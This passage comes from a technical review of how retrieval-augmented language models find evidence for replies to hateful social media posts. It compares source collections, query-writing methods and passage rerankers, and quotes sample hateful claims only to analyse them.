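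The fall in safety is small, but GPT-4o-mini's average distance from a perfect score more than doubled, from 0.007 to 0.018. Damo and colleagues suspect that occasional noise in the retrieved text is the cause. Documents about discrimination also describe violence and quote slurs, and a reply that repeats such material to condemn it could still score as less safe.

They then separated raters who belonged to at least one of the targeted groups from those who did not. The in-group raters judged 43% of replies effective without retrieval and 68% with it, compared with 53% and 71% for the other raters. Retrieval seems to nearly close the gap between the two audiences, but the averages without retrieval include the dataset's unpopular replies. Leaving those out and comparing the same four models gives a smaller but still substantial gain, from 49% to 68% for in-group raters and from 62% to about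 71% for the others.

The paper also defines "in-group" loosely. Thirteen of the raters identified as women and only two as Muslim, and a woman counted as in-group even when she rated a reply about Muslims. The findings are also uncertain because the detailed results show higher quality scores from in-group raters, while the main results show lower ones.

### Comparison with earlier systems

An LLM judge preferred GPT-4o-mini with BGE-M3 to the same model without retrieval for 84% of the 5,003 posts. It preferred Command-R without retrieval slightly more often than Command-R with BM25. The judge's instructions favour responses with more facts, which helps any system given three summaries of evidence.

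Damo and colleagues also compared their replies with those of three earlier projects. They report win rates of 57.0% against Wilk and colleagues, 93.0% against a system that reranked news and Wikipedia passages, and 99.4% against replies that experts had helped to write from retrieved knowledge. The first two rates are 56.7% (962 of 1,697) and 91.9% (114 of 124) when calculated from the paper's own counts.

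The narrow win over Wilk and colleagues is the most relevant to the choice of collection, since their system used news and live web search. Even this comparison favours Damo and colleagues' system, because the judge's prompt asked for about two sentences in friendly language and they had limited their replies to two sentences. But Wilk and colleagues used the stronger GPT-4o. The result varied by group, from 50% for posts about Jews to 69% for posts about disabled people. This suggests that institutional documents can compete with the web, but does not show that they are better. Damo and colleagues also do not credit the wins to the source alone.

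### Number of passages, summaries and sources

An ablation changes or removes one part of a system to see how much it contributes. Damo and colleagues ran three ablations with GPT-4o-mini and BGE-M3 on 80 posts, ten for each of seven groups and ten others. GPT-4o-mini and Mistral then scored the replies out of 5. The table shows averages and standard deviations for different numbers of passages.

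| Passages | Specificity | Use of evidence | Persuasiveness | Conciseness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.51 ± 0.54 | 0.00 | 4.73 ± 0.31 | 4.43 ± 0.45 |
| 1 | 4.73 ± 0.44 | 4.34 ± 1.12 | 4.76 ± 0.31 | 3.79 ± 0.41 |
| 2 | 4.74 ± 0.48 | 4.31 ± 1.09 | 4.73 ± 0.32 | 3.74 ± 0.44 |
| 3 | 4.79 ± 0.47 | 4.42 ± 0.95 | 4.75 ± 0.33 | 3.74 ± 0.46 |
| 4 | 4.79 ± 0.44 | 4.48 ± 0.81 | 4.79 ± 0.30 | 3.68 ± 0.50 |
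| 5 | 4.84 ± 0.44 | 4.64 ± 0.62 | 4.84 ± 0.31 | 3.70 ± 0.47 |

According to the paper, quality levels off after three passages, yet five passages scored higher on everything except conciseness. The differences are small compared with the spread of the scores. The standard error of an average over 80 posts is the standard deviation divided by the square root of 80. For persuasiveness this is about 0.04 at both three and five passages, so the difference between the two averages has a standard error of about 0.05. The observed difference of 0.09 is just under two standard errors, as is the difference for use of evidence. A paired comparison, post by post, could be more sensitive, but the paper does not report one.

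The data therefore establish neither a plateau at three nor a benefit from five. Three is a reasonable choice because each extra passage needs another summary and could be a distractor. The spread in use of evidence shrinks steadily as passages are added, which is a point in favour of five because fewer posts may be left without usable evidence.

Persuasiveness scores were nearly the same with zero passages (4.73) and three (4.75), although the human raters had found replies with retrieval clearly more effective. The LLM judges' scores may have been too close to the top of the scale to show much of a gain, and GPT-4o-mini was judging its own replies.

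In the second ablation, giving the model summaries instead of full paragraphs raised the score for use of evidence from 4.04 to 4.42 and cut the average reply from 174 tokens to 54. It also raised the grammar score from 3.18 to a perfect 5. Full paragraphs should not make GPT-4o-mini ungrammatical, and 174 tokens exceeds the stated limit of 150, so the two versions probably differed in some other setting. Summaries save space, but this test is weak evidence that they improve the writing.

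They are also the main reason retrieval costs more, though the sums are tiny. Damo and colleagues estimate that GPT-4o-mini's replies to all 5,003 posts cost $1.22 in fees with one retriever and $0.16 without retrieval.

For the third ablation, they searched the EU and UN documents separately and together. Use of evidence scored 3.39 with EU documents, 3.66 with UN documents and 4.42 with both. But for 64% of the posts, all three passages from the combined search came from the UN, so a search of the UN documents alone should return the same three. The other 36% would need to improve by about 2 points on average to produce the overall gain over UN documents alone. That is possible but unlikely, and some other difference between the runs may explain part of the gain.

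### Do institutional sources remove the risk of misinformation?

Damo and colleagues describe their collection as "eliminating the misinformation risk" of systems that search the web. It excludes anonymous websites and pages planted by an opponent, and a reader can trace each passage to a named document, but several sources of risk remain.

A UN library contains many claims that the UN itself does not make. The search included statements by NGOs, which the UN circulates without endorsing, and other documents quote hateful claims in order to discuss them. For example, one of the paper's sample documents is a 2022 report on Holocaust denial and distortion on social media. Because each paragraph is limited to 150 tokens, a quoted claim can be separated from its rebuttal. The search terms were also broad, including "Nazi propaganda" and "immigration and crime". Damo and colleagues do not report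 checking how many paragraphs repeat a false or hostile claim.

Old documents can mislead even if they were accurate when published. A 2003 report can correctly state the number of asylum seekers that year, but a two-sentence reply can easily present that number as current. The collection stores each document's year, but the search ranks by similarity alone and the prompts do not include the date. Scanned documents add a small, separate risk because text-recognition software can misread a digit.

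A reliable source also does not guarantee a faithful reply. Damo and colleagues used a separate model to estimate whether the retrieved evidence supported or contradicted each reply. For GPT-4o-mini with BGE-M3, the average probability of contradiction was only 0.04, but that of support was 0.31. The remaining 0.65 was "neutral", which they acknowledge can mean harmless explanation or a claim with no source. *PEACE 2.0* (2026) uses the same collection in a working tool that shows users the retrieved paragraphs and their similarity scores. This makes checking easier, provided users understand that a high similarity score does not mean a paragraph is true.

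### Coverage and tone

The UN part of the collection has 13,396 documents under "human rights" and 8,040 under "women", but only 406 under "Muslim", 178 under "Jews" and 164 under "LGBT+". These counts overstate the imbalance somewhat, because each document appears only once and a general human rights report may discuss several groups.

The number of documents is a poor guide to what a search will find. EU documents make up less than 1% of the collection, yet at least one was used for 36% of the test posts, including all ten anti-Muslim posts, even though the collection has only 11 EU documents on Muslims. One of these is a 2024 survey of Muslims' experiences in the EU, and such a report may contain more usable facts about discrimination than hundreds of resolutions. Only UN documents were used for posts about women.

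Coverage also depends on what a post claims. One post in the paper says that Jews control Hollywood because they can have films banned and directors censured. A human rights library is unlikely to explain who bans films. GPT-4o-mini's reply with retrieval compares the claim to *The Protocols of the Elders of Zion*, an antisemitic forgery, which at least adds some history. But it doesn't address the supposed bans, and instead recommends "a more nuanced understanding of the complex dynamics in the film industry". The reply also reads like an official statement, and Damo and colleagues recognise that such language may seem out of place on social media.

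### Fact-checks, NGO reports and a comparison of source types

Martone and colleagues come closest to a direct comparison of sources. They built two small collections. For the first, they started with 8,920 fact-checking articles, kept only those by signatories of the International Fact-Checking Network's code of principles, read 2,398 by hand and selected 427 that dealt with harmful claims about the targeted groups. The second contains 280 entries from NGO reports, each pairing a myth about a group with a rebuttal. Building both collections, together with writing guidelines and test posts, took about five person-months.

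GPT-4o mini then answered 108 hateful posts containing misinformation, once using a fact-check, once using NGO material and once using both. Experts revised the replies, and members of the public rated them on a five-point scale. Replies based on fact-checks scored 3.37 for correcting false claims, those based on NGO reports scored 2.43 and those based on both scored 3.46. For promoting empathy with the targeted group, the scores were 1.96, 2.96 and 2.91 respectively. Replies based on both also scored highest for challenging the stereotype and discouraging others from agreeing with the post.

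These differences come from the instructions as well as the sources. The instructions required replies based on fact-checks to be unemotional and those based on NGO reports to show empathy. Martone and colleagues also wrote the test posts from the fact-checks, so every post had a matching fact-check, whereas a real post may contain a rumour that nobody has checked yet. The results still support combining sources, because the facts and the understanding of a stereotype often come from different organisations.

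The following comparison is partly a matter of judgement, since few of these properties have been measured.

| Collection | Authority | Freshness | Coverage | Tone | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| News and Wikipedia archives | Fairly high | Fixed until updated | Very broad | Neutral | Quoted hate, old figures |
| Live web search | Varies by page | Very current | Very broad | Mixed | Unreliable or planted pages |
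| ChangeMyView arguments | Low | Fixed until updated | Whatever users debate | Conversational | Unchecked facts, wrong side |
| Human-written replies | Depends on the writers | Slow to extend | Groups the project chose | Suited to replies | Too few facts |
| Model-written debates | Low | Limited by the model's training | Any topic the builder lists | Suited to replies | Invented facts |
| UN and EU documents | High | Old reports remain | Uneven | Formal | Old figures, quoted claims |
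| Fact-checks and NGO reports | High after vetting | Fact-checks follow the news | Known claims and myths | Neutral or empathetic | No match for a new claim |

### A procedure for choosing a collection

A builder can compare candidate collections before writing any replies:

1. Gather at least 100 recent posts of the kind the system will handle, with enough for each targeted group to reveal gaps. Next to each, note what a good reply would need, such as a population figure, a fact-check or a legal definition. Mark the posts that need no outside fact. In Nath and colleagues' dataset of 4,784 posts, about half did not lead to a web search.
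2. Find out who publishes the missing facts. National statistics offices, vetted fact-checkers and NGOs that work with the targeted groups are good places to start. A few hundred well-chosen documents may be enough.
3. Search each candidate collection for every post and count how often the top three passages include something usable. Report the count separately for each group, because a good average can hide a group for which the search finds nothing.
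4. Read the same passages for hostile claims, outdated figures and quotations without their rebuttals. Finding none in 100 passages is encouraging, but the true rate could still be about 3%. At that rate, roughly one reply in eleven would receive at least one bad passage if the system retrieves three.
5. Store the publisher, date and type of document with every passage, and pass them to the model that writes the reply. Exclude types that merely record other people's opinions, keep each false claim together with its correction, and set an expiry date for statistics.
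6. Add web search if the remaining gaps concern recent events, and restrict it to a list of approved sites. Keep collections of arguments or finished replies separate from the evidence, so that the model can borrow their wording without citing them as sources.
7. Repeat the test with new posts every few months, and after any event that sets off a new wave of hate.

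## Turning a hateful post into a search query

Even a good collection returns poor passages if the query is poor, and hateful posts often make bad queries.

Many hateful posts are short and say very little. Chung and colleagues compare "Islam is a disease" with the debate claim that a universal basic income would help the labour market adapt to automation. The debate claim includes a policy, a benefit and a cause, and a search for any of these could find evidence. The only search terms in the hateful post are "Islam" and "disease", which often appear together in hostile text.

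Other posts contain no claim to check, including about half of those in Nath and colleagues' dataset. Only 12.1% of the posts in that dataset made a specific false claim, while 32.8% expressed stereotypes and 4.4% expressed conspiracy theories.

### Searching with the words of a reply

Chung and colleagues proposed searching with words that a good reply would contain. They used CONAN, a set of anti-Muslim posts with replies by NGO operators. A program extracted keyphrases, the words and short phrases that carry a text's topic, from each post and reply. A new post has no reply yet, so they also trained a small model to predict the reply's keyphrases from the post. They left out replies of fewer than ten words, such as "Any evidence?", because these contain nothing to search for.

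The keyphrases went to a BM25 search engine, which returned the 25 best-matching articles from the news and Wikipedia archives. A program then split the articles into sentences, scored each one against the query and kept the best five. The score was ROUGE-L, a measure of word overlap:

$$F_1=\frac{2\cdot\text{LCS}}{m+n}$$

Here m and n are the numbers of words in the sentence and the query. LCS is the length of the longest series of words that both contain in the same order, with gaps allowed.

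The table shows what this procedure found for "Islam is a disease". The NGO operator had replied that Islam, like Christianity, is a religion of tolerance, and that disease does not discriminate on religious grounds.

| Source of the keyphrases | Query | What the retrieved sentences were about |
|---|---|---|
| The post | islam, disease | Whether Muslims "want to heal from the disease"; extremism as an infection |
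| The trained model | islamic law, god, christians | Islamic law and submission to God; large Christian populations in the Muslim world |
| The operator's reply | tolerance, christianity, discriminating | Islam preaching tolerance, like Christianity; disease striking people of any religion |

The scoring worsens the problem of searching with the post's own words. "Do Muslims want to heal from the disease?" has eight words and shares one with the two-word query, so it scores 2 × 1 / (8 + 2) = 0.20. "Islam is a disease" would score 2 × 2 / (4 + 2) = 0.67. Selection by overlap therefore favours short restatements of the query, which is useful only if the query resembles the answer. The trained model's keyphrases were only partly successful. The sentence about Christian populations could support a reply, but the one about Islamic law could just as easily support the poster.

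### Comparing the queries

For 48 pairs of posts and replies, Chung and colleagues had annotators rate from 1 to 5 how relevant the retrieved sentences were to the post. They also trained GPT-2 to write replies from retrieved sentences and compared its output with the operators' replies using two word-overlap scores, ROUGE-L and BLEU-2.

| Keyphrases in the query | Relevance of sentences | ROUGE-L of replies | BLEU-2 of replies |
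|---|---|---|---|
| No retrieval | – | 0.100 | 0.045 |
| Post | 3.46 | 0.094 | 0.082 |
| Predicted reply | – | 0.091 | 0.067 |
| Post and predicted reply | – | 0.103 | 0.085 |
| Operator's reply | 2.30 | – | – |
| Post and operator's reply | 3.77 | 0.110 | 0.166 |

Keyphrases from the reply alone gave the least relevant sentences because many replies never name the topic. Adding the post's keyphrases fixed this. The last row is an oracle test, which uses the operator's reply, information a real system would not have. It gives a rough idea of how much results could improve with better keyphrases. The predicted keyphrases closed about half of the gap between the post's keyphrases and the oracle by ROUGE-L, but almost none of it by BLEU-2.

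Even that modest gain is probably an overestimate. The test posts were paraphrases of posts in the training set, with the same replies attached, so the keyphrase model had already trained on the replies whose keyphrases it had to predict. Predicting keyphrases for a post about a new rumour would be harder.

The expert ratings address a separate question, whether knowledge helps once somebody has found it. One expert used sentences retrieved with the oracle query to write replies to 194 posts. The models then received the same sentences, and three operators from the NGO Stop Hate UK rated the models' replies from 1 to 5. On the 144 posts that targeted groups that the training data did not cover, GPT-2's average rating for suitableness rose from 2.26 without knowledge to 2.51 with it, and informativeness rose from 1.92 to 2.29. On anti-Muslim posts, suitableness rose from 2.67 to 3.02.

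These are small gains to mediocre scores, but the examples show how retrieved knowledge can help with an unfamiliar target. When a post claimed that Jewishness and malevolence are inherited through blood, GPT-2 without this knowledge generated a reply that Muslims are not different from non-Muslims, while its reply with the knowledge described the notion of race as a generalisation based on ignorance.

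### The model that copied its sources

Chung and colleagues also tested XNLG, a language model whose original training included reproducing its input. On the expert's test set, it had by far the highest ROUGE-L scores, 0.33 for anti-Muslim posts and 0.35 for the other groups, compared with 0.19 on both for GPT-2 with knowledge. However, the operators rated its suitableness at only 1.43 and 1.88.

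XNLG was mostly copying the retrieved sentences. In the earlier test, its replies averaged about 56 words, compared with about 15 for GPT-2, and about 84% of its words also appeared in the retrieved text. Copying scored well because the expert had written the reference replies from the same sentences and had been told to use as much of them as possible. The operators rated XNLG highest for informativeness, so that rating would not have revealed the copying either.

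Copying is especially risky when the search finds hostile text, which can happen even with the oracle query. For a post calling Islam a warlike cult, that query returned a sentence saying that a free people "can never defeat Islam" but can make war on terrorists and the governments that support them. XNLG copied the sentence into its reply, while GPT-2, given the same text, wrote that Islam is a peaceful religion.

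### Query writing by language models

A general language model can write the query, so a builder no longer needs to train a keyphrase model. *Generalized Pseudo-Relevance Feedback* (2025) describes several methods that extend the idea of searching with the answer. In HyDE, a model writes a hypothetical document to guide the search for real ones. LameR retrieves text, has a model draft an answer from it, and searches again with the draft. Noisy results from the first search can mislead the model.

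For a hateful post, the hypothetical document should be a rebuttal, because an essay that expanded on the post would retrieve more hostile text. The rebuttal may contain invented figures, like the false population statistic that GPT-2 produced, so the system should discard it after the search. The prompt in *Benchmarking Information Retrieval Models on Complex Retrieval Tasks* (2025) starts with the question of what type of document the user wants. This question is useful in moderation, where the answer might be a fact-check, a census table or a legal definition.

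Longer queries are not always better. In *Scientific Claim-Source Retrieval Revisited*, Schreieder, Khandelwal and colleagues (2026) used language models to rewrite 4,993 social media claims about science, then searched for the paper behind each claim. A search scored 1 if the right paper came first, 1/2 if second, and so on down to 1/5 if fifth, or 0 if it was not in the top five. The table gives the average scores for BM25 and three embedding retrievers.

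| Retriever | Original claim | Formal statement | Question | Short abstract |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 0.382 | 0.401 | 0.385 | 0.324 |
| GTR | 0.457 | 0.451 | 0.466 | 0.420 |
| E5 | 0.519 | 0.528 | 0.545 | 0.486 |
| GritLM | 0.633 | 0.630 | 0.608 | 0.576 |

Expanding the claim into an abstract worsened every retriever's results, and the strongest retriever did best with the original wording. Rewriting for style seems mainly to compensate for a weak retriever. It would not solve the problem of stance, because a formal version of "Islam is a disease" is still the same assertion.

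Stripping a post down to its factual claim gives similarly mixed results. Russo, Menini and colleagues (2024), in *Face the Facts!*, wrote the same claims in several styles and used them to search for fact-checks. BM25 ranked the right article first for 90.3% of neutral claims but only 77.8% of emotional ones. When a language model first extracted the bare fact, the figure for emotional claims rose to 83.5%. In a harder search for the sources behind the fact-checks, extracting the fact from posts in social media style raised one retriever's success rate from 65.2% to 68.9% but lowered another's from 65.2% to 60.2%.

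None of these rewriting tests used hateful posts. The closest recent test on moderation data comes from Nath and colleagues, who use a small language model to classify the post by type, explain the classification and write the search query. Removing this step lowered the factual score from 0.969 to 0.620, even though the system could still search the web. Removing only the search lowered the score much less. Analysing the post before searching evidently matters, but the test does not show how much of the drop came from losing the query rather than the rest of the analysis.

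Their annotators' guidelines include a good example of a query. For "Muslims commit most terrorist attacks", the query is "global terrorism statistics by perpetrator group", which drops the accusation and names the data that would settle it. An example in their prompt is weaker. For a post about a "small Jewish elite" that rules and exploits people, the query is "Jewish people controlling the world", which would match a conspiracy website very well.

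### Splitting a post into claims

A single post may need several searches. In a test post from Martone and colleagues, the writer says that Canada is trying to make it illegal to protest "against LGBTQ stuff" and asks whether people will still be allowed an opinion. The claim about protests calls for a fact-check, which explains that a proposed Ontario law would temporarily ban acts of intimidation near certain properties. The question about opinions relies on the unstated myth that LGBT+ people want special rights, which an NGO report answers.

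To find such reports, they compared each post with every myth by embedding similarity and read the pairs that scored above 0.4. Only 108 of the 213 posts ended up with suitable NGO material, so similarity matches still need checking. The survey by Bonaldi and colleagues mentions a related 2023 method, in which Akazawa and others chose replies by the stereotype a post implies.

The right wording for a query also depends on the collection being searched. Fact-checks contain the false claim, so a query for one should resemble the claim. For example, *SemEval-2025 Task 7* (2025) is a competition in matching 28,000 social media posts to existing fact-checks, using a collection of 206,000 checked claims. Statistics and reports rarely contain the accusation, so a query for them should resemble the answer to it.

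### Missing context, coded words and other languages

Suppose a post says "They get free houses while our veterans sleep rough". The system needs to know who "they" are before it can search. *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (2026), a study of AI-written notes on X, prompts the model to read the thread and top comments first and look for signs of satire. On a hateful thread, those comments may come from the poster's supporters, so they are better used to work out what the post means than as evidence of whether it is true.

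A wrong guess changes the claim. Park and Zubiaga (2026), in *BiCon-Gate*, therefore accept a rewritten claim only if it passes a check:

$$s = 0.4\,e + 0.2\,\text{sim} + 0.4\,(1-c)$$

A separate model estimates whether the original, read in context, implies the rewrite and vice versa, and e is the lower of the two probabilities. The value c is the higher of the corresponding probabilities of contradiction, and sim is the cosine similarity. If s is below 0.5, the system uses the original wording for retrieval. With invented numbers, the rewrite "Refugees get free houses" might have e = 0.9, sim = 0.8 and c = 0.02 in a thread about refugees, for a score of 0.91. "Muslims get free houses" might have e = 0.1, sim = 0.75 and c = 0.3, and the system would reject it because its score is 0.47.

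In tests on dialogues, replacing pronouns raised the share of correct documents in BM25's first 180 results from 73.9% to 76.5%, and the check did not reduce that gain. The check is meant to protect the later step of judging the claim. It suits rewrites that should keep the post's meaning, but it would wrongly reject a query written to find a rebuttal.

When a post uses coded language, a system needs to look up what the code means before searching for evidence. In "(((They))) own the media", the triple brackets are an antisemitic code for Jews, but many keyword search engines discard punctuation and would search for "they own the media". Few tests cover this kind of post, and Nath and colleagues say their dataset may under-represent coded hate.

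When a post and the collection are in different languages, translating the post into the collection's language is a strong default. When Schreieder and colleagues translated German claims into English to search English papers, BM25's score rose from 0.078 to 0.252 and GritLM's from 0.494 to 0.573. Combining the original and the translation did worse than using the translation alone.

Hateful posts may be harder to translate than scientific claims. *Multilingual Hate Speech Detection and Counterspeech Generation* (2026) lists faithful translation and cultural fit among the main challenges. A German post in *SemEval-2025 Task 7* jokes that people who believe in elections also think the *Ordnungsamt*, literally the "order office", cleans the kitchen. A literal translation loses the pun and produces a query about kitchens.

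### A procedure for writing queries

1. Read the thread and work out whom the post targets, in which country and when. Look up any code or slang.
2. List the stated and implied claims. The post about veterans claims that refugees get free houses and that veterans are homeless, and implies that one causes the other. Some of this may be true, and the reply should not deny it.
3. Decide which claims evidence could answer. Send doubtful cases to a search anyway, because the classifier that Nath and colleagues built identified the type of post correctly only 70.3% of the time.
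4. For each remaining claim, write one query that states it neutrally, for fact-checks, and another that names the evidence needed, such as "refugee housing entitlement UK". Leave out insults and any figure that you hope to find. If the task is to explain the post, keep its slang.
5. Translate the queries if the collection is in another language, and have a fluent speaker check a sample.
6. Run the new queries and the original post on at least 50 posts. Have someone who does not know which query produced which results mark the top five passages as useful, useless or hostile. Keep the rewriting step only if it finds more useful passages without adding hostile ones.

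The results usually reveal what is wrong with a query:

| What comes back | Likely fault | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Passages that repeat the accusation | The query restates the post | Name the evidence that would settle the claim |
| Medical articles about disease | The query takes a metaphor literally | Search for the implied claim, or do not search |
| The right topic but the wrong group or country | The rewrite dropped the context | Restore the group, place and date |
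| The same passages for many different posts | The query is too general | Split the post and search for each claim |
| Only passages that agree with a figure in the query | The query assumes its answer | Remove the figure |
| Evidence about a claim that the post never made | The rewrite changed the meaning | Return to the original wording |

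## Ranking passages by whether they answer the post

A good query retrieves useful passages, but the model that writes the reply usually receives only the first few candidates. The reranker is meant to put the most useful passages at the top.

### Resembling a post and answering it

For the post "Muslims are invading our country", keyword scoring and embeddings both gave the highest rank to a hostile passage that agreed with it. To help with a reply, a passage must address the post's claim, oppose it and supply evidence the writer can use. The hostile passage only addresses the claim. "Nobody is invading our country" addresses and opposes it but supplies no evidence. The census sentence does all three, though it resembles the post less than the other two passages do.

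Cosine similarity also can't show which of two texts answers the other, because it is the same in either order. The census sentence can answer the post but not the reverse, and swapping them leaves the score unchanged.

Zhou and Chen (2025), in *Optimizing Retrieval for RAG via Reinforcement Learning*, measured a similar gap outside moderation. They checked whether a retrieved document contained the answer and whether a model given that document answered correctly. In ordinary question answering, retrievers that did well on the first test usually did well on the second. But on PubHealth, a set of health claims to verify, an older retriever beat a state-of-the-art one on the second test despite doing worse on the first. On a set of real Google queries, at least one retriever led the model to the right answer for 77% of questions, but the best single retriever did so for only 43%. The collection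 often held a passage the model could use, but the retriever ranked a different one first.

### How a reranker produces a score

An embedding retriever processes the post and the passage separately, so it can embed millions of passages in advance. However, it has to summarise each passage before anyone knows which post that passage might answer.

A cross-encoder takes the post and one candidate passage as a single input. Each word in the passage can affect how the model interprets each word in the post, so the model can compare a "not" in one with the claim in the other. A final layer turns the result into a score, and a program sorts the candidates by score. Because each score depends on both the post and the passage, the model can't compute scores before the post arrives, and it has to run fifty times to rank fifty candidates.

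The meaning of a high score depends on the training data. A training example is usually a query with some passages that suit it and some that do not. If the examples come from web searches, the model learns to predict which page a searcher would want. Someone who searches with the words of a hateful post may well want a page that agrees with it.

A language-model reranker states the question in words. Its prompt contains the post and the passage, asks whether the passage is an effective reply, and requests "Yes" or "No". The program does not wait for the answer. It takes the raw scores z that the model gives to the two possible next words and converts them into a probability:

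$$P(\text{Yes})=\frac{e^{z_{\text{Yes}}}}{e^{z_{\text{Yes}}}+e^{z_{\text{No}}}}$$

Suppose "No" has a raw score of 1 for each of two passages, while "Yes" has a raw score of 3 for the first and 1.5 for the second. The model would output "Yes" both times, but the probabilities of "Yes" are 0.88 and 0.62, so the first passage ranks higher. Some rerankers sort by the raw score of "Yes" without converting it to a probability.

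A builder can change the question in the prompt to suit the task. If the task is to explain a post, the prompt could ask whether the passage helps a moderator understand what the poster meant. A definition of hostile slang should then get a high score. A small model may not follow the new question without further training.

### Reranking knowledge for counterspeech

Russo (2025), in *TrenTeam at Multilingual Counterspeech Generation*, tested both kinds of reranker on hateful posts. The data came from a competition at *The First Workshop on Multilingual Counterspeech Generation* (2025), where the organisers, Bonaldi, Vallecillo-Rodríguez and colleagues, supplied 596 posts from Multi-Target CONAN, each with five knowledge sentences and a new reply that used one or more of them. Software translated the English data into Italian, Spanish and Basque, and native speakers corrected the translated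 replies. Each language had 396 posts for training, 100 for development and 100 for testing.

The dataset did not record which knowledge sentences each reply had used, so Russo inferred this from word overlap. A program compared every knowledge sentence with each sentence of the reply and with the whole reply, and kept the highest ROUGE-L score. Sentences scoring above 35% counted as useful. Russo chose that threshold so that every training post had at least one useful sentence, and the average was about two per post.

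Russo then fine-tuned a multilingual cross-encoder and a reranker built on Gemma, a Google language model with 2 billion parameters. The measure of success was average precision, which rewards a ranking for placing useful sentences early:

$$AP=\frac{1}{R}\sum_{i=1}^{R}\frac{i}{r_i}$$

R is the number of useful sentences, and r<sub>i</sub> is the rank of the i-th useful sentence from the top. If the two useful sentences are at ranks 1 and 4, the score is (1/1 + 2/4) / 2 = 0.75. At ranks 2 and 5, it is (1/2 + 2/5) / 2 = 0.45. In both cases, a model given the top two sentences receives one useful sentence. At ranks 3 and 4, the score drops only slightly, to 0.42, but the model receives no useful sentences. For a system that passes on a fixed number of passages, the number of useful passages among them is a better measure than this score.

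The table shows the mean average precision over the development posts.

| Reranker | All | English | Italian | Spanish | Basque |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-encoder, as released | 0.637 | 0.625 | 0.659 | 0.648 | 0.616 |
| Cross-encoder, fine-tuned | 0.753 | 0.772 | 0.753 | 0.753 | 0.732 |
| Gemma, as released | 0.670 | 0.660 | 0.687 | 0.685 | 0.647 |
| Gemma, fine-tuned | 0.764 | 0.782 | 0.792 | 0.780 | 0.702 |

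Fine-tuning helped both models in every language, but the scores are inflated because each test has only five candidates. If two of the five are useful, a random order scores 0.59 on average. On a scale where a random order is 0% and a perfect order is 100%, the cross-encoder reached only about 11% before fine-tuning and the Gemma reranker about 19%. Fine-tuning raised these figures to about 39% and 42%. With two useful sentences among 50 candidates, a random order would score only 0.11, so a good reranker would have far more room to improve on it.

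The labels are another weakness because they measure closeness to one reference reply. A sentence that would have supported an equally good reply counts as useless if the writer did not copy it. The labels can also miss a sentence that the writer used but paraphrased. For example, if a 15-word sentence in the reply keeps six words, in order, from a 20-word knowledge sentence, its ROUGE-L score is 2 × 6 / (15 + 20) = 0.34, just below the threshold. A reranker fine-tuned on these labels therefore learns which sentences these writers tended to copy as well as which ones help.

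### Selecting and writing in separate steps

Russo then gave the top two sentences to Llama-eus-8B, a version of Llama 3.1 adapted to Basque, which had been further trained to write replies from such sentences. In the alternative system, the same model received all five sentences and learned to choose among them and write the reply in one step. The table averages the results over the four languages.

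| System | Judge score | ROUGE-L (%) | BLEU (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma reranker, then writing | 1123.3 | 46.7 | 38.3 |
| Cross-encoder, then writing | 1044.9 | 44.5 | 36.4 |
| Selecting and writing in one step | 951.4 | 45.5 | 34.9 |
| Reference replies | 1134.6 | 100 | 100 |

The judge score comes from an LLM that ranks competing replies, so it is meaningful only relative to the other entries in the same language. Both reranking systems beat the one-step system on this score in all four languages. The overlap scores are weaker evidence. The paper describes both reranking systems as closer to the references, but the cross-encoder system had a lower average ROUGE-L than the one-step system. The measure also favours reranking, because the rerankers had learned to find the sentences that the reference writers copied.

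The judge's preference is a reason to try a separate selection step with a small model. But Russo reports one result per system, and an 8-billion-parameter model may be unusually bad at choosing passages and writing the reply at once. The Basque scores are also doubtful because the judge was a further-trained version of the model that wrote the replies.

One of Russo's examples shows the limits of reranking. The post says that women should stay at home and raise children. For the English reply, the Gemma reranker chose a sentence about how, fifty years ago, women working full-time earned 59 cents for every dollar men earned. It also chose one about a survey in which 41% of working women would prefer part-time work if they didn't need the money and 17% would prefer full-time work. The model copied both sentences and added that women should be free to choose their own job.

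The pay figure is out of date and does not address the claim. The survey may help the poster, since it leaves 42% of the women unaccounted for, and some of them may have preferred not to have a job. Only the sentence the model added answers the post. The other candidates were hardly better. One, for example, reported how often somebody had cited Lady Gaga and Angela Merkel. Reordering the candidates therefore could not have produced a well-supported reply.

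### The results of the shared task

Eleven teams submitted 28 sets of English replies to the competition. The teams could use the supplied sentences or find their own. The table compares some of these entries with the reference replies.

| English entry | Judge score | ROUGE-L (%) | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|
| MilaNLP, run 3 | 2523.0 | 19.0 | 84.7 |
| NLP@IIMAS, run 2 | 2498.5 | 14.7 | 73.5 |
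| CODEOFCONDUCT, run 3 | 2394.5 | 16.2 | 88.3 |
| Reference replies | 1175.5 | 100 | 32.7 |
| Russo, Gemma reranker | 1145.5 | 53.9 | 36.3 |
| Hyderabadi Pearls, run 1 | 861.0 | 53.1 | 28.7 |

The two measures rank the entries in almost opposite orders. Russo's systems had the highest ROUGE-L in all four languages, while the judge's top-ranked entries shared few words with the references. The judge also ranked 12 of the 28 English entries above the references. Its top-ranked entries were more than twice as long, which may have influenced its rankings, although one entry with an average length of 54.2 scored only 301.5. The leaderboard contains no human ratings to show which measure was more accurate.

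In *MNLP@Multilingual Counterspeech Generation*, Moscato, Muti and Nozza (2025) studied the effects of translation and of filtering the background knowledge. They apparently competed as MilaNLP, whose entries had the highest judge scores in English, Italian and Spanish. Their best Basque entry came fourth with a score of 2242.5, while their other two scored only 430.0 and 422.5. The leaderboard identifies entries only by number, so it is unclear how much of their success came from filtering. Still, the Basque results suggest that a setting that works in three languages can fail badly in a fourth.

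The competition also cannot show which way of selecting knowledge is best, because the teams used different models, prompts and training. A fair comparison would keep the writing model fixed and change only the passages it receives.

### Scoring stance directly

A reranker like Russo's has to learn stance from its training examples. Jiang and colleagues measure stance separately in *ReZG* and its earlier version, *RAUCG*. Their system searches ChangeMyView for a post that agrees with the hateful post, then takes the comments that argue against it. The collection holds about 2,800 posts and 63,000 comments, excluding comments with more downvotes than upvotes.

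To find Reddit posts that take the same side as the hateful post, Jiang and colleagues trained an embedding model on two datasets of statements for and against various topics. Training moves statements closer together if they take the same side on a topic and further apart if they take opposite sides, so "immigration helps the economy" should end up far from "immigration harms the economy". The system calculates the cosine between the stance embeddings of the hateful post x and each Reddit post p, and keeps the 30 posts with the highest values.

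It then scores every comment c under those posts:

$$\chi(c,x)=\alpha\cdot\text{SEM}(c,x)+\beta\cdot\text{STA}(p,x)$$

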